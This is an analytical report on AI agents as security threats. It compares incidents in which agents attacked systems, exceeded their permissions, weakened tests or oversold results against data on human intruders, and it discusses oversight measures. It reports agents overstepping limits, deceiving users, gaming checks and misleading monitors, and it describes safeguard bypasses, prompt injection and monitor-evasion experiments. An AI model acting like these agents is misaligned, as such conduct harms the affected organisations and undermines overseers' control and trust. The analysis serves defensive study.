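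The product safeguards were on, but the operators got past them by posing as employees of security companies doing defensive tests. The model also overstated its results, sometimes reporting credentials that did not work or presenting public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its output. Anthropic saw this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The company detected the campaign as the provider of the model, banned the accounts and notified the victims. It published no technical traces that other defenders could use to look for the same activity, so the estimate of the model's share of the work depends on Anthropic's reading of its own logs.

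A more recent case divides the work more clearly between a human and AI agents. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials in under six hours* (2026) describes an intruder, probably after money, who first broke into an organisation's cloud systems and then built a group of agents from a coding chatbot and written instructions. The agents scanned for and collected thousands of credentials in under six hours, handling errors and changing network addresses without an operator. Like a deployed agent, they started with access already in place.

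Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published in May 2026, describes a move from early experiments to industrial-scale use of AI models.

An agent is an intruder's tool when a person chooses the victim. If it attacks someone nobody told it to attack, the agent itself is the intruder. The capture-the-flag incidents fall between these two cases, because testers ordered an attack but the agent picked a victim outside the exercise. ROME is closer to the second case, because nobody had asked for an attack.

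Prevention depends on whether a person is using the agent as a tool or the agent is itself the intruder. When the agent is a tool, someone has hostile intent even if the model does not, so a provider can ban the customer and police can look for a suspect. When the agent is the intruder, there is no hostile person to deter, but its deployer can cut its access or switch it off. An organisation that only owns the attacked system can do neither, so in both cases it has to detect the activity and shut it out.

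Cases in which a person directed the agent are still useful evidence about agents that act alone. They show what agents can do inside real organisations, which few controlled tests measure. But they don't show whether an agent would choose to do the same things undirected, and people supplied some of the judgement that an unsupervised agent would have needed. The table compares the cases.

| Case | Who set the goal | Boundary | Safeguards | Who noticed |
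|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's four incidents | Testers set a hacking task; the model chose the real victims | Missing | Product filters off | Anthropic, months later |
| Meta, OpenAI and Google models at Irregular | The same | Missing | Probably off, as is usual in such tests | Irregular told the developers in late July |
| ROME | Nobody asked for the actions | Crossed from inside | Cloud firewall; model still in training | The firewall, then staff |
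| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Human operators | Operators attacked outside networks | On, but deceived | Anthropic, as the provider |
| Credential theft, 2026 | A human intruder | The intruder had already broken in | Not known | Google's investigators |

### What companies choose to report

All of these accounts reached the public through someone with an interest in the result, usually the developer. Anthropic searched its records and published what it found, but Google learned of its cases in late July and did not disclose them until the *Wall Street Journal* asked. Willison (2026), who keeps an index of accidental attacks by AI developers' models, quotes the newspaper as reporting Google's reasoning that the intrusions had done no harm and the model had ended them. If that reasoning decided what was disclosed, the public would hear only about the cases that went badly and could not learn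 how often an agent breaks in and then stops.

Outsiders have found several incidents that developers had not reported. According to Willison's index, four researchers discovered that OpenAI agents in training had spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages on public wikis. Three of the four then reported that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a public software collection, in May. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its systems afterwards and found edits by OpenAI's agents, failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool, and hundreds of thousands of data queries. After a breach involving Medicare, OpenAI's chief strategy officer said the company had added monitoring so that staff could stop a training run immediately if a model reached the internet in forbidden ways.

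Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and reported nothing else of similar severity, but that result depends on what it counted as serious. In October it described further activity by its agents on outside websites, and the *New York Times* found that this included 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department form. These did little harm and may have fallen below the threshold, but someone estimating how often agents stray outside their tasks would want to count them.

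The number of known incidents can't be used to estimate how often they happen. The first three Anthropic incidents involved 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, but most of those runs may never have put the model in a comparable position. The published cases also come mainly from hacking tests, because developers searched those first. Companies that use agents for ordinary work have had fewer records to search and less reason to search them.

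In response to Meta's disclosure, a group of US senators wrote a letter calling for federal testing standards, containment requirements and a duty to disclose incidents (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). Mandatory disclosure would reduce the selection problem if it also covered intrusions that an agent abandoned or that caused no damage.

Selection also affects how much we can learn about containment from the cases. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) separates the configuration errors at Meta and Anthropic from OpenAI's July case, in which agents broke through a working boundary. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, treats both kinds as failures of containment more than as stories about a new attacker, and argues that long-established security practice still decides the outcome. He is largely right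 about the incidents at Irregular, since Anthropic believes that none of its four would have happened if the machines had been offline as intended. Because the agents in those incidents used an open connection, the incidents are not evidence that the agents could have broken through a working boundary.

The cases are still relevant to ordinary deployments, where the deployer often opens the connection on purpose. A coding agent with internet access starts where Opus 4.7 was after about 1,800 failed actions, but with its safeguards on and no instructions to attack anything. Whether it oversteps then depends much more on its task and training than on its ability to escape.

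## Observations from agents in everyday use

Most agents are never asked to hack anything, but they can still do harm while writing code, tidying files or managing servers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may be overeager, understanding the goal but going further than the user would allow. It may misjudge what an action will affect. Someone else may redirect it through prompt injection. Or it may pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice. An overeager or mistaken agent has no adversary behind it, so access limits and monitoring designed for intruders help in these cases only if they also catch accidents.

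### Accidents with authorised access

Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour. In one example, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate versions of a project's code), and it began deleting branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only those on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the running job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague. A third agent got a login error and, without asking, began searching settings files for other access keys.

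The third agent searched for keys, as an intruder would after breaking in, so a monitor built to detect intruders might notice it. The deletions look like normal work by an authorised account, and only someone who knew what the user meant could recognise them as mistakes.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes larger accidents that the company's automatic reviewer prevented. In a long session, an agent tried to stop processes in about two thousand containers and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Another agent, asked to set up read-only access to billing data, chose a role with full administrative control of the account. That role would be a serious gain in privileges for a human intruder, but the agent chose it while handling a routine request that needed only read access.

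The best-known public case is disputed. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* relays a *Financial Times* report about Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes in December 2025. The agent reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour outage followed, mainly affecting China.

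Amazon blames the interruption on "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and denies that AI caused it. It says the event affected one service for tracking customers' costs, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. Amazon told reporters that Kiro requests authorisation by default, but the employee involved had broader permissions than expected. Employees had described at least two disruptions involving AI tools, but Amazon calls the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false".

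Amazon's statement does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment, so the two accounts differ mostly over what to blame. Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary script with the same permissions could have done the same damage, but the permissions don't explain why Kiro chose to delete the environment. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to prefer its explanation, and the newspaper's sources are anonymous. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to live systems, which is sensible whichever account is correct.

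### Why approving every step fails

Claude Code originally asked users for approval before running each command or changing a file. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these requests, rising to 97% by August 2026. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are inattentive. However, users rejected 39% of Claude's plans and only 3% of individual requests, which suggests that they think harder about a plan than about the commands that carry it out.

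Anthropic tested whether 1,053 paid testers would refuse a dangerous request from a coding agent. Partway through a session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The automatic reviewer blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers blocked only six that it had allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), barely more than the reviewer alone.

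The testers had less to lose than they would have had on their own projects, and Anthropic had a product to promote. People may be more careful with a real company's database. But the artificial setting doesn't explain the decline during a session as well, because the setting stayed the same throughout.

Even an attentive reviewer would struggle with the volume of approval requests. If a careful check takes 30 seconds and a task produces 200 requests, checking them all takes 100 minutes. An engineer running four such sessions in parallel would spend six hours and 40 minutes on approvals. These numbers are illustrative, but Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, a promotional article for Anthropic, describes an engineer who runs three or four sessions at once and left one agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m.

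An agent that waits for approval can work only as fast as its reviewer and stops when the reviewer sleeps. It loses the endurance that makes it resemble a continuous operator, and much of its value to the user. Many users therefore turn off approval requests. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

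A local sandbox reduces the problem because the agent doesn't need to ask permission for actions that stay inside it. Anthropic's sandbox lets the agent write within the project folder but denies network access by default, and it cut permission requests by 84%. In the example above, 200 requests would become 32, and the engineer's four sessions would need about an hour of checking. That is manageable during the day, but there would still be nobody to answer requests at 3 a.m.

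Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Watching for an agent to go off course uses a person's attention better than judging each command. It still requires someone to watch the agent and understand what it is doing.

### What the automatic reviewer misses

The automatic reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to persuade it to approve an action. Anthropic reports that the reviewer caught 83% of 52 real overeager actions, missing about nine. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is about 8% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or someone later flagged, so it omits harmful actions that nobody noticed.

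In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Human colleagues also struggle with vague instructions, but they can ask for clarification.

Claude Code also limits repeated attempts by returning to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of being missed, an agent that kept trying would get an action through before the third block about 43% of the time. The limit is therefore much more effective against an agent that might try a thousand times than against one that needs only a few attempts. The person who takes over may by then be approving requests out of habit, although three blocks in a row might make them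 more attentive.

Anthropic does not recommend auto mode as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems, but auto mode appears to be a large improvement over how people actually review long sessions.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Security engineers call a trusted program a "confused deputy" when someone else tricks it into misusing its authority. Ordinary access checks do not catch this because they check whether the program is allowed to do something, not for whom it is doing it. An agent is unusually easy to confuse because it receives instructions and data as the same kind of text.

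In Anthropic's phishing exercise, an agent sent out credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Both the employee and the agent were confused deputies, since the agent used the employee's access to carry out someone else's instructions. The company observes that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. Only limits on which files the agent could read, or where it could send data, would have stopped the loss.

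After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt on the company's chat system, and someone pointed out that internal agents read those messages too. Staff then added a marker to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

Claude Cowork had a flaw with the same structure, which let a user's documents leave through an approved connection. The egress filter checked where the request was going but not on whose behalf it was made. Anthropic's servers could not determine this either, because a request from Cowork looked the same as one from any other customer.

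Agents have become much better at resisting instructions hidden in files and web pages. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to run 72 such attacks ten times each. No attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% of attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparable mode of Codex. OpenAI has since updated that mode. Even with no successes in 72 scenarios, the Claude models could still be vulnerable in up to about 4% of similar scenarios. The testers also tuned the attacks against an older Claude model and did not adapt them to each new one. The results do not cover cases where a user is tricked into giving the agent the instructions directly.

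### Penetration tests of agent products

Companies sometimes rely on their existing security systems to contain a hijacked agent. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two tests from 2025 in which IBM researchers attacked proprietary agent products. They conclude that poorly protected agents can act as "controllable insiders", meaning programs with trusted access that an outsider can direct.

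The first product helped developers find and fix bugs reported on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Anyone allowed to post a bug report could include instructions that the agent could read but that didn't appear on the normal page. When the project's owner asked the agent to look at the report, it followed those instructions. The researchers ran their own commands on the company's servers and reached stored copies of other customers' code.

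The development team had reasoned that an owner who assigned a report to the agent was consenting to "any and all actions" it took, but the owner could not see the instructions. The team had also trusted its existing monitoring, which was designed to detect outsiders and raised no alarm because the activity came from an internal service instead of an unfamiliar address.

The second product let customers build their own agents, which could run code on the provider's servers. In one test, the model recognised that the requested code might be unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. The container running the code allowed unrestricted outgoing traffic and held sensitive internal information. It also kept data between sessions, so one customer might have been able to read another's data.

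Both tests used products from 2025, and the first used open models that the company ran itself, so a current model might refuse more of these instructions. A newer model would not have fixed the excessive access or the missing network limits, however. The researchers also had the first product's source code, though they believe a determined attacker could have learned enough without it. In February 2026, Eykholt and colleagues reviewed OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant, and found that it usually ran with all of its user's privileges and that its main session had no sandbox by default. A hijacked session could in theory change the assistant's settings and turn off its protections.

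### METR's study of agents inside AI companies

AI companies give agents some of the broadest access anywhere, so the way they use agents internally is an important test of the comparison with remote intruders. METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, examined this use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during February and March. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how staff used them.

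METR looked for conditions that would allow a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

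The agents could complete software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting an opponent's behaviour, which are the skills an advanced persistent threat depends on. On difficult tasks, the agents routinely deceived users or exceeded their limits to finish or appear to finish. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

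To test the companies' defences, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic posing as a misbehaving agent. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but would have been caught almost immediately if the monitors had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR infers that current models, which have to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, would find it very difficult to evade such monitoring. That inference looks less secure now that Anthropic has found that Mythos 5's reasoning misled a monitor into treating a real intrusion as a simulation.

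METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. In 25 of them the agent both exceeded its limits and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so METR believes routine monitoring could have caught every case if the companies had applied it.

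METR's list of incidents shows what can happen, but not how often. METR chose 18 cases from its own tests because they seemed interesting, and passed over many others. Another 24 came from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's system cards, which reflects Anthropic's willingness to publish as well as its models' behaviour. Companies contributed only two cases privately. METR warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

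The July intrusion came two months after the report. It did not quite meet METR's definition of a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had launched the agents and knew they were running. But OpenAI did not know that hundreds of them were inside another company's systems. A definition that depends on whether people know the agents exist can exclude this kind of activity.

### Published rates

A few studies count unwanted behaviour in real sessions. The largest, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), was done for the research organisation Transluce and covers 8,600 coding sessions, some from a public collection and some from Transluce's own staff. A language model checked each session for two kinds of behaviour. One was weakening the checks on the agent's work without permission, such as disabling a test or adding code to the main version of a project without approval.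 The other was overselling, in which the agent gives a false or overconfident account of its success. Zhang counted a case as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences.

The table gives these rates beside two sets of company figures.

| Sessions | What was counted | Share of sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Public collection | Severe weakening of checks | 1.9% of 4,990 |
| Public collection | Severe overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 |
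| Transluce's staff | Severe weakening of checks | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Transluce's staff | Severe overselling | 0.1% of 3,627 |
| Claude Code, flagged sessions with manual approval | Serious harm the user had not explicitly requested | 6.3% |
| Claude Code, flagged sessions in auto mode | The same | 2.4% |
| Gusto, a software company, in auto mode | At least one blocked action | About 10% |

According to Vorwerck, one Gusto engineer started 2,425 sessions in about eight months. About 46 of them would have involved a severe weakening of checks at the public collection's rate, but hardly any at Transluce's. Because the rates for these two groups of programmers differ more than tenfold, neither is a good guide for a third group. The difference may come from the models, the tasks or how people instruct their agents. Zhang warns against comparing models because each one worked on a different, non-random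 set of sessions.

The public collection is also changing quickly, so a rate measured on one version may not hold for the next. *SWE-chat* (2026), the paper that describes the collection, reports that it grew from 205 code projects in April to 707 in September, while the share of sessions using Claude Code fell from 85% to 68.8%.

Anthropic's figures of 6.3% and 2.4% apply only to sessions that its safety systems had flagged, so the rate across all sessions must be lower unless the flags miss most of the harm. The figures also don't prove that auto mode caused the difference, because users may choose manual approval for riskier work. Gusto's 10% could arise without a single dangerous action, although Vorwerck presents it as evidence that the reviewer is useful. Anthropic found that the reviewer wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless actions, and at that rate a session with 26 harmless actions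 has a 10% chance of at least one false alarm.

Evidence on rates is still limited. These figures all come from coding agents, mostly through companies that sell or study those agents, and they measure different things. None covers agents that manage servers or handle office documents, where a mistake may be harder to undo.

### Failures that an intruder model covers

Planning for an intruder works well against harm that depends on access the agent did not need. If Amazon's account is right, narrower permissions would have limited the Kiro outage. Keeping credentials out of reach would have defeated both the agent that searched for keys and the prompt in the phishing exercise.

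Such limits help much less when an agent can do harm with the access its job requires. An agent that tidies branches must be able to delete them, and one that repairs tests must be able to edit them, so it can also remove a test it failed to repair. In one of Zhang's examples, an agent did this and then reported that it had converted the tests successfully. Backups can restore the missing test, but only after someone checks the work and notices that the test is gone.

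An intruder model also does not cover plain incompetence. *SWE-chat* includes a session in which an agent repeatedly changed the wrong setting for an animation despite the user's corrections. The agent had no hostile intent, and a sandbox would not have improved the result. An organisation that treated every such failure as a security incident would soon have too many alerts to notice a real intrusion.

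## How agents differ from human intruders

Companies that investigate break-ins publish yearly figures on how human intruders behave. These figures can be used to check whether an agent is faster, more persistent or harder to notice than a human intruder.

### How long intruders stay and how fast they move

Dwell time is the period between an intruder's first access and its discovery. In the cases that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025, the median was 14 days, up from 11 days a year earlier (Kutscher, *M-Trends 2026*, 2026). Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) attributes the rise largely to espionage and to North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities. Cases of both kinds had a median dwell time of 122 days.

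Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) gives a median of only three days, from 661 cases between November 2024 and October 2025. Much of the gap is probably due to differences between the two companies' clients. About 84% of the Sophos cases came from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees, which foreign intelligence services have less reason to target. Sophos also continuously monitored many of the victims. The median for those victims was two days, compared with five for organisations that called Sophos in.

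Other figures measure intruders' speed. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) tracks breakout time, which is how long after reaching one machine an intruder moves to another. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) measures the time from entry to data theft, but gives a figure only for its fastest cases. Sophos measures how soon intruders try to reach Active Directory, the Microsoft service that manages accounts on many company networks.

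| What the figure measures | Time | Cases behind it |
|---|---|---|
| First machine to second | 29 minutes on average, 27 seconds at the fastest | CrowdStrike: criminal intrusions in 2025 |
| Entry to data theft | 72 minutes | Palo Alto Networks: the fastest of over 750 incidents |
| Entry to an attempt on Active Directory | 3.4 hours (median) | Sophos: 661 selected cases |
| Start of attack to data theft | About 79 hours | Sophos: the same collection |
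| Entry to discovery | 3 days (median) | Sophos: the same collection |
| Entry to discovery | 14 days (median) | Mandiant: its own 2025 investigations |

Each company sees only the intrusions that somebody discovered and asked it to handle. The median leaves out intruders nobody ever notices, so true dwell times are probably longer. Ransom demands lower the median because they reveal the intrusion. Attackers informed the victim in 14% of Mandiant's cases, and in 44% of those involving ransomware. All four companies also sell protection against fast intruders.

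The figures may include people who had help from AI, since CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks attribute some of the acceleration to it. Mandiant and Sophos saw much less AI use. In its year of cases, Sophos could verify only one attacker's use of generative AI, which was to fake a video. The 2025 figures are therefore a reasonable human baseline, but later ones may not be. According to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026), CrowdStrike's latest threat-hunting report includes automated attacks, whereas earlier editions counted only intrusions with a person at the keyboard.

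By these standards, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were not unusually fast. They took 4 hours and 53 minutes to get from their first foothold to full control of cluster machines. The median intruder in the Sophos cases tried to reach Active Directory sooner, although trying is easier than taking control and the systems differ. Hugging Face shut the agents out within about 58 hours, less than both median dwell times.

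In *When the attacker has no human left to catch*, Werner argues that detection built around the hours and days a person needs will fail against agents. Human intruders now have an average breakout time of 29 minutes, so this kind of detection already fails against many of them.

### The labour behind a major operation

An operation against a government department or a power grid takes far more work than an ordinary criminal intrusion. A rough lower estimate for an advanced persistent threat is 10,000 hours of skilled labour, or about five years of full-time work for one person.

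The estimate draws on the SolarWinds operation of 2019–2020, in which hackers linked to the Russian state hid malicious code in updates to a widely used network product. Technology executives told the US Senate that at least 1,000 engineers had worked on it, but their companies were among the victims and had reason to exaggerate. If 200 people worked 40-hour weeks for eight weeks, the total would be 64,000 hours. The 200 people and the eight weeks are guesses, so the lower estimate leaves a wide margin.

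On a scale of hacking operations from RAND, an American research organisation, a sophisticated criminal group has up to ten people and $1 million for one operation. If ten people each work 160 hours a month for six months, they work 9,600 hours in total, which can be used to check the order of magnitude.

Suppose that an operation needs W hours of human labour, and that N agents each work V times as fast as a person. Let F be the share of their actions that they devote to the operation. If they have human skills and can divide the work perfectly, the operation takes

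T = W / (N × V × F)

If an operation would take one person 10,000 hours, a hundred agents that work five times as fast as people need 20 hours if they do nothing else. If they have to hide the operation among their assigned work and can use only 1% of their actions for it, they need 2,000 hours, or about 12 weeks. Oversight can therefore slow an operation a great deal even if it never identifies a bad action.

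Agents cannot divide real work perfectly. If 5% of the work has to happen in sequence, a hundred agents finish only about 17 times as fast as one. They also cannot shorten some waits, such as the weeks before a victim installs an infected update.

Raw agent-hours are a poor basis for comparing agents with human intruders. In the July intrusion, about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. If all of them had worked from the first exposure of private files until the mass stop early the next morning, they would have put in about 14,600 hours, more than the estimate for a major state operation. Yet Hugging Face believed that a capable person could have found the same weaknesses, and the agents spent many of their hours on duplicated or fruitless work.

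Policy researchers use the term "highly autonomous cyber-capable agent" for a system that could attack well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight. It would have to be at least as capable as the ten-person group on RAND's scale. It would also have to obtain computing power and money, coordinate its copies and survive attempts to shut it down, and it might need to improve itself. The July agents did not qualify because they relied on OpenAI to run their models.

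One way to estimate when such systems might arrive is to extend the trend in task length, taking as the threshold a task that would occupy a person for a month (about 192 hours). METR found that GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, could complete software tasks of 6 hours and 34 minutes half the time. The number of doublings needed is

log₂(192 / 6.57) ≈ 4.9

At seven months per doubling, agents would reach the threshold in late 2028. AISI's figure for hacking tasks in mid-2025 was 1 hour and 20 minutes, which would have to double 7.2 times to reach the threshold. That would happen in 2030 at eight months per doubling, or in the first half of 2028 at AISI's revised rate of 4.7 months.

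These dates are extrapolations, and the threshold is low. A month of one person's work is only about 2% of a 10,000-hour operation, and a system that fails half the time would struggle with steps that allow only one attempt. Skills such as staying hidden may also improve more slowly than programming or hacking.

### Whether an agent ever tires

An agent doesn't sleep or tire. This is a smaller advantage over organised criminals than it sounds, because they can already choose when to attack. Sophos found that intruders launched 88% of ransomware outside business hours. However, about 70% of the week is outside business hours if those are 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays, so the preference is real but weaker than it first appears. It is clearer at night, as about 37% of attacks with a known starting time began between 11 p.m. and 3 a.m., compared with the 17% expected by chance.

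Agents also have limits that people don't. A run stops when its token budget is used up, and its operator can end it at any time. After that, the agent does nothing further unless someone or something starts another run, whereas a human intruder who loses a connection can come back the next day from another computer.

Memory also limits agents. According to the software company Elastic, Hugging Face's responders noticed several signs of an autonomous agent. The agents repeated actions that had already succeeded, followed strong technical moves with malformed or pointless commands, and produced incoherent text. Some of the repetition may have come from agents working in parallel rather than from forgetting. Still, an agent that has lost track of its progress can use up much of its budget in a loop.

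An agent can also be wrong about what it has achieved. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the operators found that some credentials Claude reported did not work. An agent that mistakes a failed step for a successful one may stop too early or base its next steps on access it does not have. Running longer doesn't correct the mistake unless the agent checks its work.

The longer an operation, the more these errors matter. METR's figure of 6 hours and 34 minutes for GPT-5.2 falls to 55 minutes if the model has to succeed 80% of the time instead of half. Suppose that an operation has ten steps and that an agent completes each with probability 0.9. Its chance of completing all ten at the first attempt is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If it can try each step up to three times, and the attempts are independent, the chance rises to

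(1 − 0.1³)^10 ≈ 99%

An agent's endurance is most useful when failed attempts have no consequences, such as when the agent studies its own copy of a program. Endurance helps much less when one failed attempt alerts the defenders.

### Notes that outlast a run

Agents can get around several of these limits by saving what they have learned, so that a later run or another agent can continue from that point with a fresh budget. The operation then resembles a team working in shifts, as it did in July, and can last far longer than any single run.

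The operation is also less likely to end by accident when many copies hold the same notes. If ten agents have the notes, and each has an independent 50% chance of stopping on a given day, the chance that all ten stop that day is about 0.1%. But agents on the same infrastructure do not stop independently, as happened when many July agents were lost at once.

Notes can spread mistakes as well as discoveries. Any one of the July agents might have wrongly assumed that an automated scorer would read its transcript, but hundreds acted on that assumption because they shared their ideas.

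An agent's notes are also a weak point that defenders can exploit. During a long operation, the agent has to store addresses, credentials and findings somewhere, and whoever controls that storage can read or erase them. This is easier when the agent's only storage is a folder its deployer provides than when agents can write to a shared service or a public website, where they may rebuild whatever the defender erases.

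### Noise and stealth

According to Mandiant, some human intruders avoid attention for more than a year by using legitimate credentials and tools already on the system, often on network equipment that ordinary security software does not cover. Intrusions involving one stealthy program, BRICKSTORM, lasted 393 days on average.

The July agents behaved very differently, taking about 17,600 recorded actions in five days. Elastic compared public accounts of the attack with the detection rules it already sells and found that it had rules for several stages. The rules are triggered by activity that is hard to avoid, such as a data-processing program suddenly starting a shell, a process collecting credentials, or a connection to an unusual destination. They apply whether a person or a model gave the command.

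This is encouraging for defenders, but Elastic already knew how the attack had unfolded when it matched its rules to it, and it replayed the attack with mock data. Elastic does not claim to cover everything the agents tried. Even when a rule matches, defenders may not respond, as Hugging Face's missed alerts showed.

Sophos points out that speed makes human intruders noisier too. The known cases probably also overstate how noisy agents are, because quiet agents are less likely to be detected. METR judged agents weak at stealth early in 2026, but the July agents had little reason to be stealthy, since they focused more on the imagined scorer than on Hugging Face's security staff.

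An agent can also be hard to notice even when it isn't hiding, because its ordinary work already looks suspicious. It reads many files, uses credentials, downloads software and runs unfamiliar programs. In August, CrowdStrike (2026) reported that AI agents were producing 2.5 times as many leads for its threat hunters as manual activity. The company's press release says that leads from agents "grew at" 2.5 times the human rate, while Expert Insights' *AI Agents Now Trigger Risky Endpoint Behavior At 2.5 Times The Rate* (2026) applies the figure to the number of leads in the first quarter of 2026. Either way, analysts have much more agent activity to sort through.

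CrowdStrike already discards nearly all the leads it sees, sending customers roughly one alert for every 140,000 leads. Security Management's *Artificial Intelligence Is the Weapon and the Target, CrowdStrike Report Finds* reports totals of more than 14 million leads a day and 36,000 alerts a year.

When intrusions are rare, even a good detection rule produces mostly false alarms. Suppose one agent session in 10,000 involves an intrusion, and a rule flags 99% of those sessions but also 1% of the harmless ones. Only about 1% of the flagged sessions will involve intrusions. An analyst who investigates each one will spend nearly all their time on agents doing their jobs, which makes an agent that reaches a harmful result through individually plausible steps harder to notice.

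### The agent as an insider

Outside intruders increasingly use valid credentials. Palo Alto Networks found that identity weaknesses played a material role in nearly 90% of its investigations, and Sophos traced 67% of its cases to causes such as stolen or guessed passwords. An agent, by contrast, is given its credentials by its deployer. This makes an insider, such as an employee or contractor who misuses legitimate access, a closer comparison than an outside intruder.

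Of the intruders covered by the published figures, North Korean IT workers come closest to being invited in. They pass a hiring process, receive accounts and work alongside colleagues. Their median dwell time of 122 days shows how long authorised access can hide an unwelcome purpose. But they deceive their employers about who they are from the start, whereas a deployer knows it is giving access to an AI agent.

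An agent is harder to keep out and to recognise than an intruder because the deployer has given it access. But the deployer also has control that an intruder's victim lacks. The deployer decides in advance which accounts the agent receives, can record every command, and knows which run to stop. Using these controls makes an agent easier to contain than an intruder, though it is harder to contain if the deployer relies on defences at the point of entry.

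Some of the usual protections against insiders do not apply to AI agents. An employee has a salary and a reputation to lose, and colleagues may notice a change in their behaviour. Companies also divide sensitive duties between two people so that one can catch the other's error or fraud. If the duties are instead divided between two copies of the same model with the same instructions, both may make the same mistake.

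### Aims that end with the task

A limited aim generally makes an agent easier to contain. An agent whose only goal is to finish its task has no reason to remain once it has done so, or once it is told that it can stop, as Anthropic's reruns with its internal research model showed. The SolarWinds hackers, like other espionage groups, wanted to stay and would not have left if told they could stop.

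An agent's targets are also harder to predict. Security teams anticipate human groups by asking who would profit from stealing their money or secrets, or from disrupting their work. Few would have guessed that hundreds of agents would attack Hugging Face to learn how a test was graded. Elastic lists such inefficient choices among the signs of an agent, but these signs help defenders only after the attack has begun.

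### What the developer can stop, read and change

A human intruder can move to another computer, but most agents depend on a model in a provider's data centre, so the provider can stop every agent that uses an account by closing it. An agent also cannot easily copy a powerful model to another machine, because a large model's files are about 100,000 times the size of a bulky piece of malware and running it requires specialised processors. This makes containment much easier, unless someone runs an open-weight model on their own hardware, where no provider can cut them off. Stopping a model also does not remove the programs and stolen keys it has left on other machines, as OpenAI learned when later agents reused them.

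Investigators rarely know what a human intruder is thinking, but an agent often writes down its plans. A monitor that reads this text may notice an intrusion before it starts, which makes containment easier for the company running the model. The text is less useful when the agent's reasoning is mistaken. Mythos 5, for example, repeatedly stated that its targets were simulated, though they were real. Victims outside the company can't use the text at all because they see only the agent's actions.

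A developer can also retrain a model to change how it behaves, which nobody can do with a criminal group. GPT-6 Astra overstepped far less than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own test. Over months, this helps containment, but retraining comes too late for an incident in progress, and most deployers have to wait for the developer to do it. Training can also make a model's behaviour worse, as OpenAI's training for persistence did before the July attack. A deployer who switches to a new model also loses some of the evidence about how the old one behaved.

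### Shared weaknesses

Two employees may respond differently to the same fraudulent email, but copies of one model with the same instructions tend to respond alike. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and a hidden instruction has a 1% chance of misleading each one. If the chances are independent, about ten agents should be misled, and at least one almost certainly will be. If the copies always respond identically, there is a 99% chance that none is misled and a 1% chance that all 1,000 are. The average is the same in both cases, but the second can produce a company-wide disaster.

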